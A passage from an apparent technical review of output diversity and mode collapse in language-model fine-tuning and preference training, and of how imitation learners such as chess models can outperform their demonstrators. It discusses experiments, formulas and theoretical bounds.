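$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_y \operatorname{Var}(q(y))}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_y b(y)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{2\textstyle\sum_y p(y)\,b(y)}_{\text{alignment}}\Big].$$

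This follows from writing each model's probability as $p(y)+b(y)$ plus a random deviation that averages to zero over the runs, then squaring and averaging.

The variance can't be negative, so differences between runs always push towards collapse. In an extreme case, each run trains on a single reply from the pool, and the model repeats it to everyone. Half of the runs produce a model that always says yes, 40% one that always says no, and 10% one that always makes the false claim. The average over runs matches the pool exactly, so the bias is zero, but every model has collapsed completely and the ratio is 2.38. If each run instead trains on ten replies drawn from a large pool, and the model reproduces their proportions, the expected ratio falls to 1.14. With 100 replies, it is 1.01.

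The squared bias also pushes towards collapse, but the alignment term can push in either direction. It is positive if the models favour responses that are common in the data, and negative if they favour rare ones. A model that started at equal thirds and has barely moved has a squared bias of 0.09 and an alignment of −0.17, so it is more varied than the pool. One that started at 90% yes and has barely moved has a squared bias of 0.29 and an alignment of +0.11, and its ratio is 1.94. A model's variety after a short fine-tuning run therefore depends partly on where it started.

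To measure the three terms, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one language, the models started from random settings. They were too varied after the smallest amounts of data but too repetitive after most amounts. In the other language, the models had first learned to favour certain common tokens. After 500 training sequences, their expected ratio was about 4.5, and variance between runs was more than enough to account for the excess. The alignment term was slightly negative at that point, and where it was positive, it accounted for at most 31% of the excess.

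They also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can be from that of its data:

$$|C(q)-C(p)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The proof considers pairs of independent responses. A match between two responses is one possible event, so the model and the data can't differ in how often it happens by more than the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in probability for any event. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. That divergence is twice the KL divergence for a single response, so the limit is the square root of the single-response divergence. For example, a model that gives "yes" probability 0.8 and each of the other replies 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.32 from the ten writers. Its collision probability can therefore differ from theirs by at most 0.57,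 and the actual difference is 0.24.

As a model's KL divergence approaches zero, its outputs must therefore become as varied as its data. But the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens. If a model's cross-entropy is only 0.01 above the minimum per token, the total excess for a 100-token reply is 1, and the formula then allows any difference. The guarantee is therefore almost useless for long texts, though it is useful for one-word answers.

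### Surveys and computer programs

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small open models, which already had instruction training from their developers, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a question with its answer options. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for those options with the answers of at least 60 respondents from that group. The table gives the median collision ratios before fine-tuning.

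| Model | General Social Survey (US) | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three of the four models started with far less variety than the respondents. After fine-tuning on the largest sets, all twelve medians were between 0.99 and 1.02. The models moved towards the respondents' answers as well as their spread. The median total variation distance from those answers fell from 0.32–0.76, depending on the model and survey, to 0.06–0.11. Most of the improvement held for respondents whose answers were not used in training.

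A second experiment used CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Long programs almost never match exactly, so the researchers converted each program into a tree of its parts and measured similarity by how few changes were needed to turn one tree into another. Before fine-tuning, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. This made the Qwen models' programs less varied, which could be mistaken for collapse if they were compared only with the programs those models wrote before fine-tuning.

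Training on a small set of examples could move a model further from the right level of variety. Qwen 3.5 2B started at almost exactly the right level on the General Social Survey, but its ratio rose to 2.22 with a small set before returning to 1 with larger ones. On the other two surveys it rose to 1.39 and 1.34. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all the models stayed within 10% of the right level on every survey.

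That figure isn't a safe minimum for other demonstration sets. In the survey, many respondents answered each question by choosing from a list. A typical demonstration set has only one reply to each prompt, often several paragraphs long, so it gives much less evidence of how much replies to any one prompt should vary. A developer with a few hundred demonstrations should expect noticeable differences between runs, but most developers train only once and may not discover that another seed would have favoured a different manner. Training past the lowest held-out loss, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, also weakens the guarantee, because the model's cross-entropy on new examples rises.

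### Narrow data and narrow copies

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, seem at first to contradict these results. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. One line, Think, learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another, Instruct, learned from about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three versions of GPT. Both lines then went through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

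The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The base model had only general training on text.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| Preference optimisation | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
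| Remaining diversity | 38 | 34 |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both lines. But the study compares each model with the base model, not with the demonstrations it was trained on. If the two teachers gave uniform answers, a perfect copy of them would also be uniform and have a collision ratio of 1. Karouzos and colleagues similarly suggest that the Think model reproduced the narrow range of two related teachers. To see whether the Think model also collapsed relative to its data, researchers would need to sample the teachers on the same prompts.

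The difference between 62% and 38% can't simply be attributed to the number of sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after Think's SFT, and it restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. The Instruct data also left out the teachers' reasoning and added examples of calling external functions. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which usually narrows the output, though not necessarily by the same proportion for each model.

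Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct responses. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another, where nearly all the loss came from the removal of wrong programs.

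The effect was clearest in stories. In 16 attempts, the base model produced the equivalent of about seven distinct stories, and the finished models produced fewer than three. Think's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more alike in content. A language model judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A reader would notice the sameness only after reading several stories.

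Repeated plots can come directly from the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern involving a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used to fine-tune one open model.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tests the effect of the number of sources more directly. Schaffelder and Gatt made new versions of the answers to about 13,500 questions from Dolly, a set of human-written questions and answers. One Llama 3.1 model wrote all the answers in the single-source version, while four models from different families each wrote a quarter of the answers in the multi-source version. They then fine-tuned Llama models on each version and on the human answers.

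They measured how predictable the new models' outputs were to the original Llama model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. For the 8-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 1.26 after single-source training, 1.38 after multi-source training and 2.68 after training on the human answers. The multi-source model also predicted unseen human text better than the single-source model did, with a perplexity of 6.88 compared with 11.04. The model trained on the human answers had a perplexity of 4.34 on that text.

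However, the outputs were no more varied in meaning. Schaffelder and Gatt found no significant differences in semantic diversity, which was 0.957 with one source, 0.953 with four and 0.968 with human data. This measure was poorly suited to finding collapse because it compared texts on different questions. A model could give every user the same answer to a given question and still score highly if the questions covered many subjects. The single source was also a model from the same family as the one being trained, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of training a model on text very similar to its own.

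### Ten robots that each chose one direction

Learning can also fail when the data are balanced. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to push a T-shaped block that started facing exactly the wrong way. Turning it clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well. They put each demonstration in the same training batch as its mirror image, so every update weighted both directions equally.

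They trained ten diffusion policies with different random seeds and ran each 50 times. Each policy chose one direction 97.6% of the time on average, and eight of the ten never used the other. The preferred direction differed between seeds, so it can't have come from the shape of the task. A policy that splits its choices 97.6 to 2.4 has a collision ratio of 1.9. If the seeds divided evenly between the two directions, the average over policies would be balanced, and nearly all the excess would be the variance term in Skobelev and colleagues' formula.

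Pan and colleagues had also found that flow policies for this kind of task produced a single cluster of actions, and suggested this might be because the human demonstrations rarely conflict directly. That can't explain the new result, because the mirrored demonstrations were designed to conflict.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal way to turn a diffusion policy's starting noise into movements, working directly from the demonstrations without training a network. It turned both ways about equally often. From 256 starting points, it reached 174 different demonstrated movements, while the trained networks reached an average of 2.6. The diffusion method can therefore represent both directions, but the networks did not learn both.

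The researchers trace the failure to how training pairs each demonstrated movement with random noise. Clockwise and anticlockwise movements can look nearly the same once noisy, and squared error then trains the network to predict something between them. To keep both directions, the network must learn to respond sharply to small differences as the noise fades. The trained networks' response was only 5.6% as strong as the ideal one, and a small accident of training could push all the starting points towards the same side.

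One remedy pairs each movement with noise that lies close to it, so that each direction gets its own region of starting points. The less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35% of runs, and the robot did the task equally well. The remedy had drawbacks on other tasks. On one with four possible methods, the ordinary policy never used the fourth. The new training brought that method back, but it succeeded only 40% of the time, and overall success fell from 87% to 73%.

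Robot policies don't always collapse this way. The surgical policy that Datres and colleagues trained with a flow model used both safe sides of the tissue equally often. The explanation also doesn't apply directly to SFT, because language models learn token probabilities rather than how to remove noise.

### Losses that preserve variety

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six language models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with replies written by an OpenAI model. They measured diversity by Self-BLEU, the overlap in words and phrases between responses to the same prompt, so lower scores mean more variety. After fine-tuning with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, overlap between stories by a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 11.4 to 22.5, and their quality, as scored by a model judge, rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5. Five of the six models showed this pattern. The comparison is with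 the model before fine-tuning, and the replies all came from one source, so faithful copying of narrow data would explain the results as well as a fault in the loss would.

Researchers have proposed several replacement losses. The best known is GEM, from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). Its derivation treats training as a game, but Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it amounts to something simpler. For a demonstrated token $y$, GEM has the same effect on the model's parameters as the loss

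$$-\beta\ln q_\beta(y),\qquad q_\beta(y)=\frac{q(y)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_z q(z)^{1/\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Here $q_\beta$ is the model's output at temperature $\beta$, so training fits the sharpened version of the model to the data and leaves the unsharpened version flatter than the data.

The flattening applies to bad replies as well as good ones. With $\beta = 0.7$ and unlimited data, a model trained on the ten writers would say yes 46% of the time, say no 39% of the time, and make the false claim 15% of the time instead of 10%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would restore the original shares. In practice, fine-tuning usually stops long before the model reaches this limit, and the main benefit of GEM may be that it changes the model less. In the reported experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, GEM beat cross-entropy by 5 points on chat and 8 points on programming when the model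 could make repeated attempts. It also reduced the loss of earlier abilities caused by fine-tuning by 83%.

TOFU, Klypa and Cherednichenko's own method, multiplies the GEM loss by a weight based on the focal loss:

$$g(q)=(1-q)^\gamma-\gamma\,q\,(1-q)^{\gamma-1}\ln q,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the demonstrated token. As with the focal loss itself, tokens that the model underrates count for more. TOFU reduced the overlap between the Mistral stories to 12.7, compared with 14.3 for GEM, and the quality score was 4.6 for both. On grade-school mathematics problems, it raised the share that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of several attempts from 82% to 88%, but lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 60% to 47%. That exchange suits someone who can check many attempts, but not a user who sees only one.

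Chen and colleagues object that encouraging variety everywhere damages accuracy. An explanation of a rectangle's area can begin in many ways, but it has to end with the one correct number. Their method, SED-SFT, adds a penalty of $(q-\tfrac12)^2$ to the cross-entropy, where $q$ is the probability the model gives the demonstrated token. It applies the penalty only at positions where the model's two or three most likely tokens have a fairly low combined probability. The penalty weakens the training's push toward certainty without reversing it. At $q = 0.9$, it cancels about 72% of that push.

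On competition mathematics, overlap between responses was 43 with cross-entropy, 39 with GEM and 36 with SED-SFT. SED-SFT was slightly less accurate than cross-entropy straight after SFT, but after reinforcement learning it was ahead by 2.1 points on one model and 1.2 on another. The 2.1-point gain came from applying the penalty to about 30% of positions. When the penalty was applied to about 80%, the final score was lower than with cross-entropy.

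None of these comparisons tests whether the new losses bring a model's variety closer to that of its demonstrators. This may not matter to a developer who wants more attempts at a hard problem. But if the model is meant to reflect how a pool of people would answer, the new losses could give it too much variety, and more data with ordinary cross-entropy may work better.

### Annotators' taste for typical text

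Preference optimisation differs from SFT because its goal isn't to match the demonstrators. It raises the probability of responses that annotators prefer, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model that SFT produced. If $r(y)$ is the reward for a response and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $q$ is the SFT model. Small differences in reward can have large effects. Suppose two replies start out equally likely, and annotators' comparisons give one of them a reward that is 0.2 higher. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the odds in its favour become $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, so the other reply nearly disappears even though many annotators may have liked it almost as much.

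*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further cause, which it calls typicality bias: people tend to prefer text that feels familiar. The researchers take this finding from cognitive psychology and confirm it in preference datasets. As Skobelev and colleagues describe the result, annotators favour the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct.

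The effect on variety follows from the formula. Suppose that all the replies are equally good, but annotators' taste for the familiar adds $\alpha \ln q(y)$ to the reward. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y)\propto q(y)^{1+\alpha/\lambda}.$$

This has the same form as sampling at a low temperature, except that training builds the sharpening into the model. If $\alpha$ equals $\lambda$, the ten writers' shares become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, as at a temperature of 0.5. If $\alpha$ is nine times $\lambda$, they become 0.90, 0.10 and nearly 0. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this, because it only makes the reward model match the annotators' taste more precisely.

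Replacing people with language models may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge.

Studies differ on how much preference optimisation adds to mode collapse. It removed 23% of the base model's diversity in Olmo's Instruct line but only 4% in the Think line, probably because SFT had left Think with little diversity to lose. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites an experiment in which SFT preserved variety and preference optimisation reduced it. Skobelev and colleagues cite another in which reinforcement learning from human preferences made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on responses to general instructions.

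The lost alternatives may still be in the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose getting around mode collapse without further training by asking the model for several possible responses with their probabilities, instead of a single response. This would fit the earlier finding that chat models can describe distributions they fail to sample from. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no change at the time of use can restore diversity on its own, but the change they tested was switching off Think's reasoning, which is quite different from asking for several answers at once.

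### Which causes are established

With enough demonstrations, cross-entropy training moved models towards the variety of their data, whether they started with more variety or less, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that cross-entropy has a built-in tendency to collapse. Too few demonstrations can cause collapse, as the mathematics shows and the survey results suggest. Narrow demonstrations produce narrow models almost by definition, though no study has isolated the effect of adding more sources. For diffusion policies, results from ten seeds show that training can drop half of a perfectly balanced dataset.

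Preference optimisation can clearly reduce variety, and collecting more data does not remove this cause. Typicality bias is a well-supported part of the explanation, but it is uncertain how much of the collapse in deployed chatbots it causes, because developers rarely publish their models from each stage of training.

No collision ratio has been measured for ordinary chat replies written by people. OpenAssistant's volunteers often wrote several replies to the same prompt, so researchers could fine-tune a model on some of that data and compare the variety of its replies to held-out prompts with the variety of the volunteers' replies.

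## Majority voting: when the copy beats its demonstrators

Losing variety can make a copy better at its task, because the responses that disappear may be mistakes. This goes against the common belief, stated by Touvron and colleagues, that a model trained on demonstrations is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". They credited later training on comparisons with taking Llama 2 further.

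The cap holds for a copy that samples at temperature 1, as long as the demonstrators have equal weight on every prompt. At lower temperatures, the same copy can outperform all of them.

### How greedy decoding counts votes

Suppose each player in a pool finds the right move in a certain chess position 40% of the time and plays each of six wrong moves 10% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities picks the right move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5, 98% at 0.25, and always at 0. Greedy decoding, which is sampling at temperature 0, works like a vote in which the most common move wins, even without a majority.

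Now suppose the players tend to make the same blunder. They play it 45% of the time, the right move 40% of the time, and each of five other moves 3% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the model always plays that blunder. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of right moves slightly, to 44%, because the rare mistakes become less likely first. At 0.1, the share falls to 24%.

The wrong moves must therefore be spread out, but they can all come from one person. A player who slips at random will make different mistakes in the same position over many games, and the right move can still be the most common. If the player has a fixed misconception, they will make the same mistake every time, and only other players can outvote them.

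The model must also learn the shares accurately. If 26% of the pool plays the right move and 24% plays the most popular wrong one, a small error in the learned probabilities can make the wrong move win the vote.

### The theorem and its two cases

Zhang and colleagues say that a model achieves "transcendence" when it earns a higher average reward than its best demonstrator. They assume that the model has learned the pooled policy perfectly and that each demonstrator is equally likely to answer any input. Let $R(f_i)$ be the average reward of demonstrator $i$ on the test inputs, and $R(\hat f_\tau)$ that of the copy at temperature $\tau$. They prove that

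$$R(\hat f_0)>\max_i R(f_i)$$

if and only if there is some temperature at and below which the copy always beats the best demonstrator.

As the temperature approaches zero, the copy's probabilities approach those of greedy decoding. The copy's average reward is a weighted sum of its probabilities, so it approaches the greedy reward. If the greedy reward is strictly higher than the best demonstrator's, the copy's reward must also exceed the best demonstrator's at some temperature above zero. The converse holds because the range of temperatures includes zero.

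The theorem does not establish when greedy decoding beats the best demonstrator, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it does in two cases. In the first, a single expert picks at random from $m$ options with probability $\rho$ and otherwise picks the best one. The best option then has probability $1-\rho+\rho/m$ and every other option has $\rho/m$, so the best option is the most likely unless the expert always picks at random. In a position with 30 legal moves, a player who picks at random 90% of the time plays the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time, so the greedy copy always plays the best move.

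*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that a noisy expert is a realistic model of much language data. In mathematics and programming, the ideal answer may be nearly fixed, but human text contains typos and small errors, and a language model used as a teacher sometimes makes mistakes too.

In the second case, $k$ experts each specialise in a different part of the task. Each is always right in their own part and picks at random elsewhere. The best option has a pooled probability of

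$$\frac1k+\frac{k-1}{km},$$

and every other option has only the second term. With four specialists and 30 options, that is 27.5% against 2.5%. If the test covers the four parts equally, each specialist is right 27.5% of the time and the greedy copy is always right. The test must cover at least two parts, because a specialist in the only part tested would already be perfect.

The writers in the earlier example improved the copy by answering more questions on subjects they knew. These specialists answer every kind of question equally often, and the copy benefits instead because they guess at random outside their own subjects. If three of the four specialists made the same mistake in the fourth one's subject, they would outvote the only person who knew the answer.

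### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained three small networks, with 50 million parameters each, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks received the moves and results as text, but not the ratings. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths, and forfeited any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

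At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. These two networks exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The third, capped at 1500, never clearly did.

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers took 100 games that the first network played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish opponents. They used Stockfish to compare the moves the network would choose at different temperatures in the same positions. The figures are percentages.

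| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Chose the best move | Chose one of the five best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8 | 22.6 | 56.3 |
| 0.75 | 38.8 | 25.1 | 60.4 |
| 0.001 | 40.0 | 29.6 | 66.9 |

The average gain per move was only about two points, but a game had about 38 moves, and in some positions the gain was more than five points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder that most of their peers would have avoided. But even at the lowest temperature, the network chose Stockfish's top move in fewer than a third of positions, although other moves may have been nearly as good.

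Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its data were less diverse. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000. They measured diversity by the entropy of the moves played in a position, divided by its largest possible value:

$$H=\frac{-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)}{\log_2 m},$$

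where $m$ is the number of legal moves. $H$ is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Its average was highest for the games capped at 1000, lower for those capped at 1300 and lowest for those capped at 1500.

This is only weak support for the explanation. Entropy also rises when players choose among several good moves. The measurement covered only positions that occurred more than 100 times, so it left out most of the middle of the game. The three sets of games differed in skill as well as diversity. Since all three networks ended up near 1500, the limit may come from the networks, which were small and weren't given the board as input. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help separate the two explanations.

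An older family of chess models supports the main result. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes nine Maia networks, each trained on 12 million games by players within a 100-point rating band. Maia always plays the move it assigns the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues say that the version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently performs at about 1500, and that this inspired their study. The versions for players rated around 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of test positions, so weak players and much stronger players often share the same most common move.

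The evidence from language is thinner. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved the scores of several language models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia. But nobody had measured how well the people who wrote the models' training text would do on it, so this doesn't show that the models beat the people they imitated. The Llama 2 paper doesn't compare its fine-tuned model with its best annotators either, so the claim about writing remains largely untested.

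### Stronger players and the ensemble objection

Voting seems to add less when the demonstrators are strong. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million Lichess games, with the players' ratings as an input, and had it play people online. With its rating input set to 2500 and greedy decoding, Allie performed at 2260 against opponents rated 2500. With sampling at a temperature of 1 and the rating input matched to the opponent, it performed at 2136. Greedy decoding therefore added about 120 points, but Allie remained about 240 points below the players it was imitating.

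Strong players calculate several moves ahead, which a network that predicts the next move directly may fail to reproduce. The researchers added a search through possible continuations to supply the calculation that voting couldn't. Allie's own predictions of moves and results guided the search, which ran longer in positions where people would think longer. Allie's performance rating against opponents rated 2500 rose to 2528, although the network had learned only from human games.

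Some readers objected that "transcendence" is a grand name for an ordinary ensemble effect. A simple regression fitted to an expert's past judgements often outperforms the expert because it leaves out their day-to-day inconsistency, and machine learning researchers have combined weak predictors for decades. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* welcomes the paper but also interprets its result as an ensemble effect. It treats the chess model as a way to extract a crowd's knowledge, which works only if mediocre players' errors aren't highly correlated.

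Zhang and colleagues largely agree. They connect their theorem to earlier work on ensembles, and write that they have no evidence of novel abstract reasoning, "just denoising of errors". The objection is a fair criticism of the paper's title, but a model trained only to imitate can still outperform everyone it imitates, without a separate model for each person or an explicit poll. The size of the gain depends on the demonstrators. In the chess experiment it had disappeared by a rating of 1500, roughly the average on the site, so a developer who hires skilled demonstrators may benefit little from voting.

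### Errors that demonstrators share

Even very poor demonstrators can produce a good copy if their errors are independent. Abreu and colleagues simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts. The greedy copy was right more than 80% of the time. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong answers. Each expert's false beliefs were fixed, so the result depended on having enough experts whose false beliefs differed. Abreu and colleagues warn that real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it.

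Chess players certainly share some mistakes. In the positions that Jiao and colleagues deliberately selected, Maia-2's most probable move for the weakest players cuts the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, so a greedy copy of weak players would make the popular mistake every time. In 93.6% of these positions, the move Maia-2 predicted for low-rated players mishandled at least one recognisable feature, such as a threat to a piece, that its move for high-rated players dealt with.

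*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors weaken a vote. If $n$ voters' errors have correlation $\gamma$, the result varies as much as it would with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and no number of voters is worth more than ten. With very many voters and two possible answers, the majority is wrong on exactly those questions where the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Likewise, more demonstrations from the same pool won't help with questions on which the most common answer is wrong.

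Language models, which now write many demonstrations, make strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some agreement is inevitable when there are few options, but the shared errors clearly hurt voting. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weighting votes by reliability might recover some of the difference.

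The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or underlying design. Better AI demonstrators will make fewer errors, but a majority vote may remove a smaller share of those errors.

### Combining knowledge and assisting the demonstrator

A model can also outperform its demonstrators by combining facts that different demonstrators know. If one expert knows only which town a writer was born in, and another knows only who founded that town, neither can say who founded the writer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on separate facts from many experts, plus 80,000 examples of questions that one expert could answer by combining two facts.

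The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, but it answered only 34% of the questions that required facts from two experts. Simple shortcuts, such as naming whatever most often appears with the second relation, would score 20%. Rewording the separate facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37%. Having it write the intermediate fact first, here the town, raised the score to more than 60%. Each step then required only a fact that some expert had supplied. The experts in this test made no errors, so the gain did not come from voting.

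*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) studied three robot tasks that operators could hardly do by remote control, such as carrying a plate of loose tomatoes. Operators succeeded in at most one of ten attempts. An AI coding agent then wrote programs that filtered the operators' commands, for example by stopping the plate from tilting too far, and revised them after each round of attempts. With the filters, operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. Robots trained on the resulting data, with the same filters active, succeeded in 60% to 70%. The robots did far better than the unaided operators but no better than the assisted ones whose movements they copied, so the improvement came from the filters rather than from imitation.

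### Where there is nothing to count

Voting on whole replies makes little sense when no two are the same. Greedy decoding instead amounts to a vote on each next token. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and the model gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 at every step. The whole greedy reply then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so hardly any demonstrator would have written it. Greedy decoding may still remove misspellings and other isolated slips.

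If a long reply ends in a short answer, as in a mathematics problem, a program can sample many replies and count the final answers, which combines the support from every way of reaching the same answer. Without a short answer, the program needs a way to measure which replies agree. *ModeX* (2026) groups replies that share wording, while *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) converts each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and looks for clusters. The choice of measure can affect the result. For example, a method based on wording might count "Lend him the money" and "Don't lend him the money" as votes for the same advice because they share most of their words.

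If a question has no correct answer, even a perfect measure can't find one. When people disagree about values, the size of a group doesn't show that its view is right. For the ten writers, greedy selection of whole replies removes the false claim about the courts, but it also removes the four refusals. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) warns that choosing the largest cluster systematically discards minority views and gives the user no sign that a choice took place.

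The winning response may not be the only popular one. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of them accepted more than one response. The annotators were judging finished text, not giving demonstrations, but their judgements show how much acceptable material a single winner can leave out.

Preference training can make a model's answers more uniform for some kinds of prompts than for others. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 responses from Llama 2 to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts at various temperatures. As preference training progressed, the model increasingly gave the same answer to a factual question even at high temperatures, while its responses to creative prompts, such as requests for a poem, stayed varied.

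## Matching the demonstrators versus answering correctly

Imitation can aim either to reproduce how the pool of demonstrators answers or to give one good answer to each question. Taking a vote among the demonstrators improves accuracy by replacing their mix of answers with the most common one. Similarly, a model that learns from weak chess players but always picks its most probable move beats them because it no longer plays quite as they do.

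To make the second aim precise, let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if $y$ is a correct answer to question $x$, and 0 otherwise. A policy's value is the chance that its answer is correct, averaged over the questions users ask. Suppose both "yes, with written terms" and "no" count as correct advice about lending to a brother. The ten writers then have a value of 0.9 on that question, and so does a model that matches them. A model that always says "no" has a value of 1, although it matches the writers badly.

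Joshi and colleagues argue that users of language models mostly want one good answer. They also show that matching the demonstrator can be impossible even when answering correctly is trivial. Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely questions, each with two correct answers. The demonstrator chose a favourite answer to each question by coin toss and always gives it. Any model has a value of 1 without training, because both answers are correct. But 1,000 demonstrations cover at most half of the questions, and on the rest a model can only guess which answer the demonstrator favours. On average, it will put at least a quarter of its probability on answers the demonstrator never gives.

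### The guarantee for a small policy class

Most of the theory reaches good answers by way of matching. It assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known list of candidates, the policy class $\Pi$. Maximum likelihood picks the candidate that gives the demonstrations the highest probability, which amounts to minimising cross-entropy. Foster and colleagues prove that this choice comes close to the demonstrator's policy, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance:

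$$D^2(p,q)=\sum_y\left(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2.$$

If the demonstrator never errs, this distance limits the copy's errors directly. Every wrong answer has $p(y)=0$, so it contributes $q(y)$ to the sum. The wrong answers together contribute the copy's error rate, which therefore can't exceed $D^2$. In the version that Joshi and colleagues prove, $n$ demonstrations give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

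$$\text{demonstrator's value}-\text{copy's value}\;\le\;\frac{6\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, about 10,500 demonstrations reduce the gap to one percentage point. Doubling the number of candidates requires only about 400 more.

If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the general bound is the square root of the same expression, and reducing the gap to one point takes about 1.1 million demonstrations. Foster and colleagues show that the number of extra demonstrations needed depends on the variance of the demonstrator's results. Random choices by the demonstrator add to that number only when they include bad answers, not when all the answers are equally good.

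Foster and colleagues also show that longer responses need not require more demonstrations. In earlier theory, the number needed could grow with the square of the number of steps, because one slip could lead a copy into unfamiliar situations where it would slip again. Foster and colleagues instead compare whole sequences and count a sequence as lost at its first departure from the demonstrator. Their bound does not depend on length if the total reward for a sequence has a fixed range and the same parameters are used at every step, as in a language model. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the copy worse. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

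Under the same assumptions, consulting the expert during training provably brings no general advantage. DAgger's benefit in the running tasks described earlier is consistent with this result, because those tasks violated the assumption that the learner has a policy available that can match the expert. The expert saw a target speed that was hidden from the learner.

### What a varied pool does to the premise

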